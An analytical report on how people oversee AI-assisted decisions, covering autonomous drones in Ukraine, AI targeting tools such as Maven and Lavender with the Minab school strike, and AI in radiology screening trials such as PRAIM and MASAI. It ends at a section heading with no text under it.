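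Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, among other sources, gives a rival explanation in which the captain asked about the plane by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had since given to a US Navy jet that really was descending. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships. However, its timeline shows a crew member briefly calling up track 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit, and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, well above its real speed, so someone may well have read out another plane's figures. But the timeline doesn't show that the other plane was descending, and the inquiry blamed stress and a crew that saw what it expected to see.

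The officers trusted their colleagues' reports and didn't compare them with the instruments, so this was not a simple case of algorithm aversion. Telling them to trust the computer more would have helped only if they had looked at it, which is why the inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between operator and weapon. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function called target lock, which former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko describes in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. A steep dive can also break the link by pointing the drone's antenna away from its satellites.

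Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But once the signal is lost, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance or a family walks up to it. This period may be short, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

Whether drones also choose targets in combat is harder to establish. Zhluktenko says that all the systems now deployed keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. But in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of one of these drones, the Hornet, towards a rough area more than 100 miles away. AI then directs them onto military targets "as they find them",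 according to the expert, which would make them autonomous weapons. Zhluktenko is closer to the units that fly the drones, and the expert describes what Ukraine can do rather than a particular strike. However, units may use the Hornet in both ways, with a person choosing the target in some strikes and AI choosing it in others.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says "the operator is still needed", but in the expert's example the operator chooses the area but not the target. The operator guides the drone there, and it then searches for the target and identifies it independently. The same expert warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could malfunction and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

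Official figures also don't show how often drones attack without an operator's approval. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, but "AI-guided" covers both a drone that follows a marked truck and one that picks the truck. In the ministry's trials, drones had to fly two kilometres and detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The trials test whether drones can find a target, but they don't show that units let them attack without approval.

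Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. This loitering munition can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator involved. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets by themselves. Autonomous guidance alone doesn't establish that the drones that struck Kyiv chose their targets.

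Outside Ukraine, the most disputed case is the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use against retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security found no reports that the US military has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

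Software that follows a target chosen by an operator is therefore in routine use. Software that chooses targets itself clearly exists too, and has probably done so in combat. Outsiders can rarely prove that it did so in a particular strike, because a drone leaves the same wreckage whether it picked the target or an operator did. Anews, reporting on the treaty talks of November 2026, makes the same point about public information in general.

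The number of drones may push armies toward weapons that fire on their own more than jamming does. Anduril advertises teams of drones under "a single human operator". If 200 drones each found a target within the same 20 minutes, and a proper check took 30 seconds, the checks would take 100 minutes in total. Even with every communication link working, that would need the full attention of five people, and a single operator would have only six seconds per target.

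### When the machine might do better

Defenders of autonomy cite speed and accuracy. The speed argument is very strong for missile defence. Hawley, who criticises Patriot's automation at length, still accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires it, and warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed. A similar argument applies to drones that face jamming, since a drone that needs a working link all the way to its target may never hit anything. Horowitz told Schneider that autonomy over the last stretch becomes an absolute necessity for armies that fight under heavy jamming.

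Horowitz argues that today's guided weapons generally make civilian casualties less likely than the area bombing of the Second World War did. Horowitz adds that commanders have every reason to reject unreliable weapons, because their own lives depend on the weapons they use. The comparison with area bombing is fair and shows the value of steering a weapon precisely to a target, but it doesn't show that software chooses targets better than people do.

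People also make bad decisions about when to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

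The distinction is useful, but Patriot shows that the sky isn't always a simple setting. Hawley explains that the automatic mode suited Safeguard, which was meant for the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk seemed acceptable. The Army then put the same logic into Patriot, which shared its airspace with thousands of friendly aircraft. The setting matters less than whether anything harmless looks like the target to the sensor. Very little resembles a missile skimming the open sea towards a warship. According to Teslova, though, Ukraine's recent long-range attacks have gone after supply vehicles, and a military truck can look much like a civilian one.

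## How people review target lists produced by AI

In a planned air campaign, armed forces mostly attack from lists, and people do most of the checking before anyone fires. Reviewers usually see only a record of the target, with coordinates, images and a label such as "naval base". Whether their review works depends on how long they have for each record and whether the record is still accurate.

### From a satellite image to a strike

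The military calls the steps that lead to an attack the kill chain. For a fixed target such as a building, the American kill chain can begin years before a war, when specialised analysts classify the building as a military target and enter it in a database. That step has layers of oversight, according to a former senior defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. But the entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike.

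When a campaign approaches, planners generate a target list from the database and rank the targets, for example by distance or by the chance of destroying them. Staff match each target to a weapon and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts harm to civilians based on the weapon's effects, the surrounding buildings and the people likely to be there. Lawyers advise whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. If it is approved, a launch crew carries it out and analysts assess what the weapon hit.

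Every step after the first relies on the label in the database. If a building is labeled "naval base" but is now a school, the person estimating the damage may assume it holds sailors instead of children, and the lawyer will assess an attack on sailors.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven Smart System comes between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews in this chain. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. Before the war with Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

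Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A lawyer who receives such a draft starts from a case for the strike, which could anchor their judgment, just as seeing the software's answer before the image anchors a radiologist's.

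Maven's image recognition finds things that nobody has listed yet, such as a truck or a missile launcher. Military Times, citing Pentagon data, puts its accuracy at roughly 60%. A reviewer who looks at the image can catch many of the mistakes. But when planners take a target from a database, the entry may be wrong even if the software processes it perfectly.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

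The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. Researchers from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had developed Maven with the corps, and watched one exercise.

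Kahn and colleagues cite this as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but Probasco compares numbers of staff. Probasco aimed to explain how the Army and its contractors built the software, and deliberately left out details of how the Army uses it. The study therefore doesn't show that 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000 did. The exercises end with live fire at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby.

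The study gives one good example of oversight. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They used the system regularly and could easily consult the developers, which staff in a war may not be able to do.

Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer told C4ISRNET in 2024 that the corps could already complete a "target pass" in under a minute.

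### How much time each target gets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person who reviewed 1,000 targets without a break would have 86 seconds for each. No armed force would organise the work that way, and the figure changes a great deal with the number of reviewers and the time they start:

| How 1,000 targets are reviewed | Time per target for each reviewer |
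|---|---|
| One person, 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 people on duty at all times, one of them per target | 29 minutes |
| 20 people on duty at all times, four of them per target | 7 minutes |
| One person, 12 hours a day for the two weeks before | 10 minutes |
| Any number of staff, then one commander who approves every target within 24 hours | 86 seconds for the commander |

Extra staff don't help the commander in the last row, who can gain time only by starting earlier, sharing the approvals or approving targets in groups. If reviewers reject one candidate in five, they have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, and the lone reviewer's time per candidate falls to 69 seconds.

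The United States has not published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, how long they took or how many targets they rejected, so the 86 seconds is a benchmark rather than a measured review time. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no figure. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000 targets, or about 430 a day, which would give the lone reviewer 200 seconds for each.

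### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli army has used two decision-support systems in its war in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender searches data about people to suggest who may belong to an armed group. One account gives the time spent on each target, but the army disputes that account.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender based on what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them. By that account, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after checking several hundred of the names by hand and finding about 10% of them wrong. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

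The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting focused more on the commanders. Kahn and colleagues cite some of it and conclude that the early claim about seconds-long checks was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Their conclusion appears in one footnote of a paper on another subject, so it weakens the officers' account but does not refute it. The officers may have described only one unit or one phase of the war.

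If the officers were right about the check, it would have caught almost none of the system's mistakes. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and most of them would pass a test of whether they were men.

The confidence level matters even if the officers were wrong about the 20 seconds. It is an operating point, like the threshold in cancer screening. In an invented example, a strict threshold produces 10,000 names, of which 5% are wrong. A commander who wants more targets lowers the threshold, which adds 10,000 names, of which 25% are wrong. The list doubles, but the number of people on it by mistake rises sixfold, from 500 to 3,000. The commander has chosen to accept these extra errors, without any change to the software.

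The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on the threshold the army set, and a database that cross-references intelligence can still be a decision-support system if officers use its output to choose names. The main disagreement is over how carefully people examined each name, which outsiders can't determine without the army's records.

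### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that no other country in the conflict uses Tomahawks.

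The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had a website.

Counts of the dead differ. Early figures ranged from at least 165, reported by NPR, to at least 175, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed to Iranian state media. State media have also given a total of 182, with 168 children and 14 adults. The Minab prosecutor's final count, from early April, was 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and one teacher's unborn child.

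Amnesty International also puts the toll at 156, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and a UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reports that at least 123 were children. The prosecutor's count is probably the best guide, because it is itemised and comes from an Iranian official with no obvious reason to understate the toll.

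### How the school stayed on the list

Early explanations conflicted. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the building was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Officials involved in the inquiry have since said that US records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Those records were in MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to MIDB. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the MIDB entry. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which are meant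 to protect places such as schools, so checking the target list against them might not have exposed the mistake.

The New York Times found that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Commercial images from 2018 did show it, so the official images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests, or someone may have misread them.

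The Pentagon's targeting platform had alerts for records that needed re-verification, according to a CNN report summarised in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. A target with such an alert could go on the list only if a senior officer approved it, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the same report. CNN's sources said that commanders approved flagged targets anyway, including the one that led to the school strike, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

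Analysts had rushed to update thousands of records before the war. They began with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers. That order made sense for protecting American troops. Fixed sites may have seemed safe to leave because they don't move, even though the people who use a building can change completely in ten years.

Another check had almost disappeared. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, once had a team of ten working to prevent civilian harm, but cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left only one person. Such teams map where civilians are and help confirm that targets are military. The Los Angeles Times reports that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of planning. The team's reviews were voluntary, although they had become routine.

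Commanders could also order target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target that covers disagreements and new images. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this review for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it remains in question whether its leaders followed the procedure properly.

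### Did the AI get it wrong?

In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike. *Ο ανθρώπινος παράγοντας και όχι η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ευθύνεται για την επίθεση* (in.gr, 2026) reports their argument that the base was a fixed target, which people choose in advance, whereas the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. They added that AI could have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple web search would have revealed the school.

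Officials who worked on the inquiry later gave Bloomberg a less favourable account of the AI's role. They said planners had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that the company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. Palantir may be right that it had no contractual responsibility for the data or for identifying deficiencies, but the new functions show that software could do at least some of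 the checking that staff had wrongly assumed it was doing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab school strike, The Next Web reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has also said that humans decide what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. No public evidence suggests otherwise. But when a target is falsely labelled, the commander who approves it decides without knowing what it is.

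The public accounts point to stale data more than to a faulty recommendation, and reviewers need different information to catch each problem. If software mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, a reviewer can see the error by looking carefully at a current image. At Minab, the recommendation matched the record, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. Reviewing the record for half an hour instead of 86 seconds would have helped little, unless the reviewer used some of that time to check a new image or another source.

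Adding reviewers has the same limit. Suppose five people each have an even chance of noticing that a target is wrong. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss the error only about 3% of the time. If they all read the same database entry and nothing in it looks suspicious, they will all miss the error.

However, the commanders at Minab knew from the alert that the record was old, which gave them a reason to check other sources. This could have been quick, since the school was easy to find online. Some targeting experts now want software to compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. That would catch a school with a website, but perhaps not a family that had moved into an abandoned barracks. For such cases, analysts need recent intelligence, which takes time to collect. When the United States set out in 2017 to update several thousand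 old target records for North Korea, the critical ones alone took more than a year.

Maven and the order for an overwhelming first day left less time for anyone to question the false record, and some staff apparently thought the software had already checked it. AI did not create the record, though, and a slower process might have used it too. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

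### An inquiry that nobody outside has seen

Lewis also argues that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. US analysts do this check in a three-phase battle damage assessment. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they finished the first two phases within a week of the Minab strike. By early July, they had not begun the third, a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, but a US official said that the separate Pentagon inquiry was meant to replace the full review.

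Cooper ordered that inquiry in March and gave it to an Air Force general from outside Centcom, who submitted a report in April. Centcom kept the report for further review, and the official said this was because of the number of failures and how far back they went. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with people involved in the strike, even though US forces were still bombing Iran and might have learned from them.

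In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the Pentagon's report on the strike would not come out before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials have told reporters that the work has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

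## Reading scans with AI while a radiologist decides

A radiologist can compare an AI's output with the scan itself, whereas the staff who reviewed the Minab target worked from an old database record. Radiology is also where medical AI is most common. The radiology panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled 76.5% of the 1,430 AI-device authorisations listed up to the end of 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026).

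Hospitals combine software and radiologists in five main ways:

| What the AI does | What the radiologist sees first | What happens when they disagree | Errors that can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders the worklist | The scans, in an order set by the software | The radiologist's reading stands | An urgent scan without a flag waits longer |
| Marks findings during the read | The image, with marks on it or one click away | The radiologist accepts or dismisses each mark | Disease without a mark, and false marks that the radiologist believes |
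| Checks after the read | The image alone | An alert asks the radiologist to look again | Disease that both miss, and correct alerts that the radiologist rejects |
| Replaces one of two readers | The image, usually without the AI's result | Radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting | Disease that both miss, and correct flags that the meeting dismisses |
| Drafts the report | A proposed report beside the image | The radiologist edits the draft | Findings missing from the draft, and wrong sentences that sound right |

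### Changing the order of the queue

Radiologists have traditionally read scans in order of arrival. Triage software examines each new scan and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the list. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a false alarm mainly delays other patients. If the software misses an emergency, that scan waits longer while radiologists read the flagged ones first, and the radiologist who opens it may be reassured by the missing flag.

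The US hospital group Northwell Health ran software from Aidoc, a medical AI company, on more than 32,000 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Only the software detected 3% of the positive cases, and only the radiologist detected 12.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Large study finds benefit for AI in acute pulmonary embolism*. The two disagreed on 2% of scans, and the software was right in 23% of those, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. Siding with the radiologist in every disagreement would therefore have been more accurate than siding with the software, but still wrong roughly 150 times.

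Those disagreements also take time to settle. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that triage and detection tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which detections are real.

For urgent scans, the gains can still be large. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, says its average time to report a fracture fell by 83.8% after it introduced triage software. But its X-rays without fractures also came back sooner, even though the software should have moved them down the list, so something else probably improved as well.

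A randomised trial in England, LungIMPACT, tested the effect of reordering alone. The researchers ran the software every day but let it reorder the list only on randomly chosen days. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports the results for 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The median wait for a follow-up CT scan was 53 days with or without reordering. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Radiologists reported sooner with reordering, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026), but patients then joined the same queues. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, notes that the trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged.

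### Marks on the image, and why early mammography software disappointed

Computer-aided reading of X-rays dates to at least 1963. In mammography, companies such as iCAD and Hologic established the early detection software, according to Vara. Computer-aided reading was appealing because software doesn't get tired and a radiologist can dismiss a false mark in seconds.

But the false alarms created a lot of extra work. If software wrongly marks a fifth of healthy women's mammograms and five women in 1,000 have cancer, radiologists must dismiss about 40 marked mammograms for every cancer. Some of the marks also changed radiologists' minds for the worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided.

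The same paper cites a population-scale study in which readers were less accurate with the software, scoring 0.871 compared with 0.919 without it. The score is the chance that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without cancer. So the software could find tumours but still made readers less accurate overall, which testing the software alone would not have revealed.

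Software that marks findings has since spread well beyond mammography. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that marks nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

Such software can also save time, though perhaps on the wrong X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 seconds to 13.3. The whole saving came from X-rays that the AI classified as normal, where the reading time fell from 13.1 seconds to 10.8. If the AI has missed something on one of these X-rays, its output gives the radiologist no hint of it.

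### Checking after the radiologist has decided

If the software shows its result only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, that result can't influence the first reading. The radiologist sees the software's result only when it differs from their own.

Aidoc summarises a study that applied this check to 1,812 head CT scans that specialists had reported as free of bleeding. The software helped to find 22 bleeds they had missed. The specialists had reported another 504 scans as suspicious. If all 504 showed bleeding, the specialists missed about 4% of the known bleeds. The true share could be higher, because the study could not count bleeds that both the specialists and the software missed.

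### PRAIM: one tool that lowers and raises attention

Vara's mammography software combines this kind of late check with a label that radiologists see before they start reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how the software performed in PRAIM, a study at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme. The research team included Vara staff. The German programme uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

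The software labels the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist. These made up 59% of mammograms in the group of women whose radiologists used the software. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist then calls the mammogram unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net points to the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the suggestion.

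Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal, 99 seconds on safety-net cases and 30 seconds on those that were neither. Some of the difference arises because normal mammograms are easier to read. But the label also encourages faster reading, and the software offers a separate list of "normal" cases to read quickly.

The safety-net alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists rejected it for more than half of them and accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 turned out to have breast cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, since the other radiologist may have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

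The label's effect is harder to measure. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms labelled normal, or one in about 7,700. The software also assessed the control group's mammograms, but radiologists read those in a viewer without AI. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 that the software classified as normal. At that rate, the AI group's radiologists would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

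This could mean that radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of the label, far fewer than the safety net seems to have helped them find. However, the numbers are small, and radiologists who liked the software may have differed from those who didn't. The AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with a "normal" result than the control group did, which simple inattention wouldn't explain.

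PRAIM covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram. Some read the "normal" cases in it and then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, partly because that software had better tools for comparing images. This moved cancers into the control group, which the researchers had not expected, and they had to change their analysis. In effect, they compared cases with the same AI label and the same set of readers, and gave most weight to readers who often used both viewers.

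Before the adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was about 16% higher than the control group's (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4). Afterwards it was slightly lower. The results held up under several checks, but no adjustment can account for every difference between radiologists who choose AI and those who avoid it. PRAIM is better evidence of how people use such a tool voluntarily.

The study also doesn't test what happens when everyone relies on the software. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer that showed the AI's results.

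### Replacing one of two readers

In double reading, AI can take over one of the two readings of a mammogram. The radiologist does the other without seeing the AI's result, and a consensus meeting considers any case that either flags. This keeps the two opinions separate, although the people at the meeting may know which flags came from software.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested the idea by having two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. According to Eisemann and colleagues, AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4%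 fewer women. The study's senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie it was "safe to say" that AI could now replace some radiologist readings.

Software in this role needs a well-chosen threshold for flagging images, since an image may not get another reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. In a simulation where the system replaced the second reader, it cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that the mix of cases or images had shifted and the threshold needed resetting.

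### MASAI: one radiologist or two, depending on the score

MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, offers stronger evidence than PRAIM. It assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. Sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the results.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to reveal the software's marks on the image only after reading it themselves.

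The early score was meant to influence radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", in which a low score should make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high one should make them less likely to overlook a cancer. The experiments on rare targets suggest that such expectations have a strong effect, but a low score could also make a radiologist less likely to spot a cancer that the software has missed.

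| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Observational, with radiologists choosing when to use AI | Randomised |
| Women analysed | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 with AI, 5.7 without (adjusted) | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 with AI, 38.3 without (adjusted) | 20.9 with AI, 19.4 without |
| Radiologists' workload | Not compared with the control group | 44.2% fewer readings with AI |
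| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Not reported in the 2025 paper | 1.55 with AI, 1.76 without |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main measure because a system that saved work by missing dangerous tumours would lead to more of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer with AI. Because the numbers were small, the true effect could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more, which still rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit.

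Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, but they still count towards the gain in sensitivity.

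The mix of cancers found is fairly reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. The next screening rounds should show whether advanced cancers become rarer.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists and AI together found more cancers than double reading without AI, and needed far fewer readings. The trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the radiologists, because no group had AI alone and none had a single radiologist without AI.

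It does give some evidence of what the radiologists added. The software rated 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled the other 400 or so, total recalls would have risen by more than a third, from 1,110 to about 1,510. That looks like real oversight, although some of those 400 women may have had a cancer that the radiologist wrongly dismissed.

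MASAI's method is weakest when a cancer scores below 10, because only one radiologist reads the scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of the software used in MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist instead of two would have read the scans for more than half of the interval cancers.

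The radiologists' behaviour may also have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 women, detection was about 20% higher with AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. By the end of the trial, it was 29% higher. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it more, though chance could also explain the change. If trust did grow, it helped while the software was performing well, but the trial doesn't show how those radiologists would have coped if the software had started to fail.

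### Drafts for a radiologist to sign

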